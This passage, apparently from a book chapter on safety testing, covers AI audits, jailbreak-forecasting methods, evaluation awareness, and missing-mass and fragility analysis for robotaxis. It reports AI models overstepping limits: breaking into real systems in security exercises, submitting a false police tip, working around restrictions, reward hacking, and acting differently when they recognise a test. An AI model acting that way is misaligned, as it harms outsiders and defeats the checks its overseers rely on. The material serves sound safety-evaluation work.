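The ranking is more meaningful than the scores, because a target's score depends on how many of the seeds offer a chance to misbehave, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. Anthropic also built the tool, and its Claude Opus 4.5 was both one of the three judges and one of the two winners. Using judges from three companies reduces this conflict of interest, but models trained on similar text may share blind spots.

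People still come up with most of the ideas for test scenarios. Anthropic advises seed writers to brainstorm widely, borrow from real incidents and try drafts on older models, which misbehave more readily. The 70 seeds it added in January include agents colluding with each other and conflicts between professional duty and ethics. The auditor fills in the details, but it is unlikely to test for a kind of misbehaviour that no seed suggests.

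A few hundred transcripts also reveal little about rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, there is a 96% chance that the behaviour won't appear in any of 362 similar conversations. A popular model may have that many conversations in a few seconds.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Testers can learn more from a small test by measuring near misses. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. Jones, Tong and colleagues call the share of harmful answers the prompt's *elicitation probability* in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A tester who tries each prompt once will usually see only refusals, but measuring the probabilities shows which prompts came closest to failure, as the miss distance does in adaptive stress testing.

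They then use *extreme-value theory*, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score:

score = −ln(−ln p).

The score rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called *Gumbel*, in which the worst score among n prompts rises in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

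worst score ≈ c + d × ln n.

They find c and d by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to a larger n and convert the result back to a probability:

p = exp(−exp(−score)).

Suppose a tester measures 1,000 prompts. The most dangerous has an elicitation probability of 0.01, and the tenth most dangerous has 0.0001. Ten in 1,000 is one in 100, so the tenth value is roughly what to expect from the worst of 100 prompts. For simplicity, the line in this example passes through only these two points.

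| Number of prompts | Source of the value | Score of the worst | Elicitation probability of the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Test | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | Test | −1.53 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | Forecast | −0.83 | 0.10 |
| 100,000 | Forecast | −0.14 | 0.32 |

The score rises by 0.69 with each tenfold increase in prompts. If the developer sent each of the 1,000 test prompts once, there would be about a 98% chance of getting no harmful answer, and the developer might conclude that the model was safe. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst one is forecast to succeed about a third of the time.

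Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used small samples to forecast the result for the worst prompt in much larger ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the unrefined versions of both, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% were that close.

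A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more, since the average error was a factor of about 50. Most of the large misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average absolute error was under two percentage points. For a safety test, it is better to err on the high side. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

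For most of these trials, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. This takes little compute but ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller trial, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of those cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

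They also forecast whether a model given different standing instructions would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that picks the right answer may still act differently in a long task with real tools.

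Many small risks can also add up when no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses extreme-value theory to estimate the chance that at least one of n future queries will carry a risk above some limit. If a share s of all queries exceeds the limit, this chance is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For example, if one query in a million exceeds it, the chance is 63% over a million queries and 95% over three million.

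These forecasts all assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts, but not for different kinds of prompts. Users find new purposes for a model, and attackers change their approach when the first one fails. The researchers suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would at least detect gradual changes.

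### Right once or right every time

An agent that usually gets a task right may still be unfit to do it unsupervised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The set has 136 original questions, each with three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

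The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models averaged 85.8%, and the best of them reached 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least once in 16 tries, but they didn't do so consistently.

The errors were not spread evenly. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only

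0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

of the time. The actual figure was much higher, so the mistakes must have clustered in certain families. This is good news for testers, because a few repeats will often expose a weak spot once they have found the right question. Repeating questions that the model handles well teaches them little.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the results probably exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. People got 91% of the original questions right, though they didn't have to answer each one 16 times. About 73% of the models' wrong answers involved visual errors, and extra reasoning time helped much less with those than with text.

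The exam used single questions without tools. An agent's job may involve dozens of steps, each depending on the last. If each of 50 steps independently has a 99% chance of going right, all 50 will go right only about 61% of the time. An agent can notice and correct some of its own mistakes, but it can also act on one before anyone sees it.

### How often models recognise a test

A driving system tested in simulation can detect that a pedestrian is simulated only if something in the images gives it away. A language model, however, has been trained on a lot of text about AI safety tests, so it may recognize a scenario as a test, such as one where a manager wants evidence destroyed just before an inspection. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and measure it in two main ways.

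The simpler measure is how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. This gives a minimum for how often the model recognises tests, since it can recognise one without writing that down. The other measure is the *realism win rate*. A judge model is given one transcript from a test and one from real use, and the win rate is how often it picks the test transcript as the real one. The rate would be 50% if the two were impossible to tell apart.

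Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that ordinary Petri tests of programming agents had a realism win rate of only 4.6%. Giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised the rate to 32.8%. The tests measured *reward hacking*, in which a model makes a task appear finished without properly doing it, and the rate of reward hacking didn't change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the cruder tests, at least for this kind of misbehaviour. But the judge could still usually spot the improved tests, so they don't show what the agents would do if the tests were indistinguishable from real work.

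Anthropic separates two kinds of clue that an agent is being tested. Some come from the surroundings, such as a user who behaves oddly or a database that gives inconsistent answers, and testers can fix these. Others come from the task itself and can't be removed without losing the test. For example, a test of whether an agent will destroy evidence has to give it evidence and a reason to destroy it.

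For the Petri release of January 2026, Anthropic made two changes to reduce the avoidable clues. It rewrote seeds to include more concrete background, and it added a classifier that reads the auditor's messages and sends back implausible ones for rewriting. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced signs of recognition by 21.7%, the classifier by 37.2% and the two together by 47.3%. These are median relative drops, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned being tested in 40% of transcripts would do so in about 21%.

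For most models, misbehaviour stayed at about the same level. Several took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but this was because some never noticed the temptation. The researchers had moved it later in the conversation and surrounded it with routine material to make the scenarios more natural. A more realistic test can therefore produce a lower failure rate without any improvement in behaviour, because it no longer tests how models respond to the temptation.

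Researchers later extended this by letting the target criticise the auditor's drafts and choose the most convincing one. This roughly tripled the realism win rate for three of the four models and halved how often the models mentioned being tested. The researchers also placed programming agents inside the software that people really use, with its own instructions and tools. Combining the two methods gave the most realistic tests, but the win rate stayed below 50%.

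The effect on behaviour depended on the model. With the more realistic messages, two Claude models behaved slightly worse and GPT-5.5 slightly better. In Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, reducing evaluation awareness also increased Claude's misaligned behaviour. Other researchers have found that concerning behaviour in other companies' models decreased when awareness was lower. Developers therefore can't apply a standard correction for evaluation awareness to test scores.

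### Why an implausible scenario weakens good and bad results

If a model behaves well in an obvious test, it may be behaving well because it is a test. If it behaves badly, it may be treating the scenario as a game or a piece of fiction in which nobody can get hurt. Suppose two models each recognise 60% of the tests they face:

| | Cautious model | Playful model |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when it recognises a test | 0% | 10% |
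| Misbehaves when it doesn't | 5% | 1% |
| Measured in the test | 2% | 6.4% |
| In real use | 5% | 1% |

In the test, the cautious model looks three times as safe as the playful one, but in real use it is five times as dangerous.

Testers can't reliably remove every transcript in which the model recognised the test, because the model doesn't always write down that it has done so. Removing the ones they can identify also biases the sample. The most dramatic scenarios are the easiest to recognise, so the remaining transcripts would mostly cover mild situations in which few models misbehave.

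The table is also based on the assumption that models never mistake real use for a test, but in 2026 some did. In a September assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it was not.

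Anthropic first explained the attacks by saying that the models believed their targets were part of the exercise, but it later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote. Its researchers reran Claude Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real had little effect on the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

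These findings weaken the excuse that a model misbehaved only because it thought the situation was a game. A model that readily assumes a situation isn't real is dangerous when it is wrong, and tests full of implausible details give it good reason to assume so. But the incidents occurred in security exercises where the models' task was to attack something and the usual safeguards were off, so they provide little evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behaviour.

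Anthropic had seen no sign of anything this severe in its pre-release tests. Those tests had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The combination was a black swan for Anthropic's testers because nobody had put these features together before, although each was familiar.

Anthropic has since built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were correct. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. The improvement is probably real, since all three models faced the same simulation, but the 30% could overestimate or underestimate how often the newer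 models would act harmfully on a live network.

### Realism against containment

The most realistic place to test an agent is the real internet, with real websites and people. Testers who use it don't need to invent search results or worry about inconsistent databases, but an agent that misbehaves there can do real harm.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access deliberately turned on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Internet access was standard in the institute's security tests at the time, but it no longer is.

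Less dramatic tests had the same weakness. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It submitted a false tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders (Associated Press, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). In a separate case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the last step (Anderson, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

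Filling in a form is a good test of a web agent, and it would have done no harm on a fictional site. The task didn't require a real police force to receive the form. The designers apparently considered what the agent should be able to do, but not which pages might be chosen at random.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these cases and others in which Claude worked around technical restrictions or exploited a software flaw. Some involved US federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins. It found most of them in a transcript review that began in July 2026, so its monitoring had not stopped them at the time.

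Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. So outsiders can't work out how common the behaviour was. The review was still going on, and Anthropic expected to report more cases.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. The tools blocked every case in the report, according to Rijo. This check was necessary but fairly easy, because the developers already knew what those cases looked like.

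The suspension protects outsiders but makes the tests less informative. Without the internet, testers have to copy websites or generate them with a model, and both bring back clues that the agent is being tested. A copied shop may have no recent reviews, and its links may not work. The tests also lack the surprises of the real web, such as a page that has changed since yesterday or a form with an unexpected question.

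A partial compromise is to let the agent read real pages while a filter redirects anything it tries to submit, buy or change to a copy of the site. In the police site case, the agent would have seen the real page, but its false tip would not have reached the police. However, the filter has to recognise every action that affects the outside world, and some of Anthropic's cases involved actions that its testers had not expected. Recorded pages are safer and work well for short tasks, but once the agent does something that nobody did during the recording, a person or a program has to invent what happens next.

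## Can one estimate the risk from cases nobody has thought of?

A test team can use its own records to estimate how often something new is likely to turn up, but not what it will be or how much harm it will do. The team therefore also needs ways to make a system cope with surprises that nobody has listed.

### Counting what has happened only once

The *missing mass* is the total probability of all kinds of event not yet observed. Suppose a robotaxi company labels each hour of driving with the most unusual situation in it. After 10,000 hours, it has seen some kinds of situation thousands of times, others a few times and 12 exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate* of the missing mass is

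kinds seen exactly once / number of observations = 12 / 10,000 = 0.12%.

So there is about a 0.12% chance that the next hour will bring a new kind of situation.

Records can be used to estimate how often situations missing from them will occur. If one hour were taken out of the 10,000 on record and shown to someone who had seen only the other 9,999, the situation would be new to that person only if its kind occurred nowhere else. This is true of 12 of the 10,000 hours. If the next hour is like the past ones, the chance that it will be new should also be about 12 in 10,000.

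The method goes back to Alan Turing and Irving J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Biologists now use the missing mass to work out how many more genomes they need to sequence, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

A 0.12% chance per hour is small for one car, but a fleet of a thousand cars would meet a new kind of situation slightly more than once an hour, at least at first.

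The estimate is also rough, because the company could easily have counted 8 or 16 single sightings by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error in the worst case is about 0.6 divided by the number of observations. For 10,000 hours, the typical error would then be nearly 0.8 percentage points, more than six times the estimate. A record with only 12 single sightings is probably far from that worst case.

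### What the estimate takes for granted

The error bounds in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) apply to independent observations from a single unchanging distribution, and driving meets neither condition. If the fleet drives through one ten-hour snowstorm, the records contain ten snowy hours, so snow isn't counted as something seen only once, even though the company has seen only one storm. The estimated risk from unseen cases then comes out too low. The company can also learn little about what would be new in Boston in January from hours driven in Phoenix in spring.

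The estimate also depends on how situations are sorted into kinds. Suppose the 10,000 hours include four floods. If "flood" is one kind, they add nothing to the 12 single sightings. If the company sorts floods into the 160 variants described earlier, by depth, speed limit and so on, each of the four is probably a different variant and counts as a single sighting. The count then rises to 16 and the estimate to 0.16%, with no change in road conditions.

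Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how strong this effect can be. They sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities, such as walking. Sorting also by the sensor's tilt and how vigorous the movement was gave 78 kinds. With still finer sorting, about 95% of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five examples. They found the same figure for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis.

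This agreement supports their claim that the problem is general less strongly than it appears to. For these figures, they used each kind's share of the sample as its probability, which gives any unseen kind a probability of zero. The 95% therefore measures how thinly the data are spread, not the missing mass. With only 275 admissions and a long list of diagnosis codes, a high figure is unsurprising.

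Even a perfect estimate of the missing mass would say nothing about harm. Regulators want to know about injuries, and *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough* gives the probability of a death or serious injury per hour as an example of how to express the remaining risk. To get from 0.12% to a death rate, the company would have to know how often a new kind of situation kills someone:

| Share of new situations that cause a death | Deaths per million hours |
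|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.012 |

At 25 mph, the 2013 US traffic death rate comes to about 0.27 per million hours of driving. The same missing mass could therefore belong to a car more than four times as deadly as human drivers or to one whose unknown situations hardly matter. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each situation by its consequences, but nobody can choose a weight for an unknown situation.

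### Coverage of real driving data

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) applied related measures to traffic in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, using drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They defined ten categories of scenario, such as another car cutting in. A program then searched the recordings for every example and found over 200,000.

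About 75% of the recorded moments belonged to at least one category. In the rest, either no other vehicle was nearby or none was doing anything on the list. Adding a "no leading vehicle" category would raise coverage to 100%.

This check is useful for finding gaps in a set of labels, but it doesn't show that the labels capture what is dangerous about each moment. A car with no vehicle ahead could be approaching deep water, and the set would still count as complete because that moment has a label. De Gelder and colleagues also used 18 tags for finer detail. All of them described the type, position, speed or movement of vehicles, and none covered the weather. They leave the question of whether the data are complete to later work.

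*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) assumes that a company's records are missing one type of scenario. It chooses how common that type might be, then calculates how many scenarios the company must record to be 95% sure of having seen every type, including the missing one.

| How often the missing type occurs | Scenarios needed |
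|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 333,000 |

These figures come from an invented distribution of motorway scenarios, and only one of the paper's four distributions is based on real data. The pattern is close to the rule behind Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which is that one needs roughly 3/p observations to be 95% sure of seeing something that occurs with probability p.

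The method covers one missing type at a time, so it can hide the larger combined risk from many missing types. Suppose 100 types each occur once in 100,000 scenarios. After recording 30,000 scenarios, the company would still be missing about 74 of them. One or another of those 74 would turn up about once in every 1,350 scenarios.

The Good-Turing estimate works well in this case. Of the 26 or so types the company had seen, about 22 would have appeared exactly once, so the estimate is 22 / 30,000, which is also about 1 in 1,350.

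### Putting a probability on "something else"

The missing mass is the total probability of everything new, so it doesn't give the probability of any particular event that nobody has thought of. In the standard Bayesian theory of rational belief, a person starts with a list of possibilities whose probabilities add up to 100%, and new evidence moves probability from one possibility to another. If a team has never thought of floods, they aren't on its list, so evidence can't raise their probability. When somebody does think of floods, the team has to add them to the list.

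One proposal is to include a catch-all, "something not on this list", from the start. An analyst who later thinks of floods splits the catch-all into "flood" and "something else", and divides its probability between the two.

Critics object that nobody can give the catch-all a sensible probability. We usually judge a hypothesis partly by how well it predicts the evidence, and "something else" predicts nothing in particular. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote of the catch-all's "utter intractability".

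De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, replies that we can have evidence about a possibility we can't describe. Suppose a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book. You may have good reason to think it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even if you have no idea what else it could be.

The reply works for a test team that has kept good records. If seven of its last ten serious incidents were not on its list when they happened, the team has reason to set the catch-all well above 5%. A team with a new technology has no such record and would have to rely on judgement. The fault-tree experiments suggest that its estimate would be too low.

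The philosophers Steele and Stefánsson raise a different objection in *Beyond Uncertainty*. To make sense of "all other ways the world might be", a person would already have to grasp the complete set of possibilities, including those they can't describe. They prefer a *subjective catch-all*, which stands only for what a person suspects they have left out, so someone who suspects nothing has no catch-all.

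Steele and Stefánsson also reject the popular rule that when a new possibility comes to mind, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. Suppose a car has stopped for no obvious reason, and engineers think a sensor fault is twice as likely as a software fault. If someone then points out that cold weather can fog the lenses, and the morning was freezing, the engineers may reasonably favour a sensor fault even more. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule fixes how beliefs should change in such cases.

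They do propose that people who expect to become aware of more possibilities should already hold the beliefs they expect, on average, to hold afterwards. In one example, a person gives sunshine a probability of 40%, cloud 40% and some other weather 20%. This person may expect the probability of sunshine to become either 60% or 20%, with equal chances, because the average is still 40%. Someone who expected an average of 30% should lower the probability to 30% now. Otherwise, a bookmaker could offer them a series of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss.

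If a test team thinks that 5% of the danger comes from hazards missing from its current list, but expects that a month of workshops would raise its estimate to 15%, it should use 15% now.

However, the rule only makes beliefs consistent. A team that puts the figure at 5% and expects to keep it there obeys the rule, even if the true figure is 50%. The rule also applies only if people can forecast their own later beliefs and trust how they will reach them.

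A decision also requires a value for the catch-all, not just a probability. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might prefer the plan in every listed case and still reject it for fear of something unlisted. Suppose the listed outcomes have a total probability of 90% and an average benefit of 10 units. If the unlisted ones do an average of 50 units of harm, the plan is worth

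0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

If they do 200 units of harm, it is worth −11. Steele and Stefánsson suggest looking at how earlier technologies turned out, but doing so is unlikely to show whether 50 or 200 is the better figure.

A gap in someone's awareness has been compared to a pothole that a driver can't see. The driver can still drive defensively, and engineers can take similar precautions with an automated system.

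### Testing whether harm accelerates

A system is especially vulnerable to surprises if a slightly worse event does much more damage. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader had secretly built up a position of about $70 billion in stock-index futures. The bank sold everything within three days and lost €6.4 billion. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, use this sale as an example of such accelerating harm. Ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less in total, because the size and speed of the actual sale pushed prices down.

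Their test for such *fragility* compares three levels of stress:

H = (result at a milder stress + result at a harsher stress) / 2 − result at the chosen stress.

The milder and harsher levels are equally far from the chosen one. If harm grows in a straight line, H is zero. If harm accelerates, H is negative for something that should be high, such as a bank's capital, and positive for something that should be low, such as the length of a queue.

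Taleb and colleagues applied the test to 12 large US banks. After a severe simulated recession, the first bank had a capital ratio of 1.639%. A slightly milder recession left it with 2.835%, and a slightly harsher one with 0.373%:

H = (2.835 + 0.373) / 2 − 1.639 = −0.035.

This bank's losses were accelerating only a little. The second bank was in far more danger when lending growth, loan losses and income all changed together. A large improvement in all three raised its capital ratio by 9 percentage points, but an equally large deterioration lowered it by almost 34.

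Ranking banks by fragility gave a different order from the ordinary stress test. One bank had only the seventh-largest fall in capital but ranked first or second in fragility, depending on the version of the test. A supervisor who looked only at the fall in capital could have overlooked it.

The test doesn't require an accurate model. Taleb and colleagues compare it to measuring a child with a faulty tape measure, which gives the wrong height but still shows whether the child is growing. But this works only if the model's error stays in the same direction. A tape that stretched more each year could hide the growth.

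Testers also have to choose the right range of stress. Take the invented robotaxi service from the blackout example, whose ten remote workers can keep up with 400 cars. The table shows how many cars would be waiting for an answer after half an hour:

| Number of cars tested | With 100 fewer | As tested | With 100 more | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 0 | 0 | 150 | 75 |
| 500 | 0 | 150 | 300 | 0 |

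The test reveals the danger at 400 cars, whether the cause is a blackout, an earthquake or something nobody had thought of. At 200 cars it gives no warning. At 500 the result is also zero, even though the service is failing, because the queue is already growing in a straight line. Testers therefore need to repeat the test with many different numbers of cars. They also have to think of the quantity to vary, and a team that never considered the number of requests wouldn't find the problem.

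### Protection that doesn't depend on a list

An operator can start by limiting its system to places where it has plenty of experience. If few kinds of event appear only once in its records for one city, and many do in its records for another, it can expect fewer surprises in the first city. But such limits don't help if conditions change before the operator finds out, as the Atlanta floods showed.

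The system can also use a *novelty detector*, which scores each input by how much it differs from the training data. Because real novelty is rare, most alarms can be false even when the detector is accurate. Suppose it flags 90% of new situations and gives a false alarm in 1% of ordinary hours. In 10,000 hours with 12 new situations, it would catch about 11 of them and raise about 100 false alarms. If the car stopped at every alarm, about nine out of ten stops would be unnecessary.

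Novelty detectors also miss some dangerous situations. Pal and colleagues point out that a rare situation can look much like the training data even when the data contain too few examples of it for the system to have learned the right response. Recognising a hazard is also not enough to ensure a safe response, as the San Antonio flood showed.

Detection can work better for a whole fleet. In the first example, the company should expect 1.2 new kinds of situation per 1,000 hours. Chance alone would produce six or more in only about one in 670 such periods. If six appear in the next 1,000 hours, something has probably changed, and the company can pause or slow the service while it finds out what. This warning comes after the first few cars have met the new situations, so it protects only the rest.

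A system that has noticed trouble needs a *safe fallback state*, a condition it can enter without fully understanding what is wrong. For a car, this usually means stopping, but stopping is not always safe. During the San Francisco blackout, stationary robotaxis blocked streets. A car should not stop on a railway crossing or in rising water, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. A trading program that shuts down may still own shares that are losing value, and a language-model agent that halts while moving customer records between databases may leave some in neither.

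A designer can give the system several fallbacks, such as stopping at once, pulling over or driving slowly to a safer place. The system must then understand its surroundings well enough to choose between them, and in a strange situation it may not. Testers can at least start the fallback from many different places and moments, including awkward ones.

*Spare capacity* helps when many things go wrong at once. With 15 remote workers instead of ten, the invented robotaxi service could keep up with 600 cars instead of 400. The extra workers would help in any emergency that raised the number of requests, but they would sit idle most of the time, and a big enough event would still overwhelm them. With 1,000 cars, the wait after half an hour would be 20 minutes, compared with 45 minutes for ten workers.

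A backup reduces risk less if a single cause can disable both it and the main system. Suppose the two systems each fail on one trip in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on about one trip in a million. But if just 1% of the main system's failures also disable the backup, both fail on about 11 trips in a million. The fire at Browns Ferry disabled several backups at once. Two different kinds of sensor, with separate power supplies and separately written software, are less likely to fail together, though heavy rain might still blind both.
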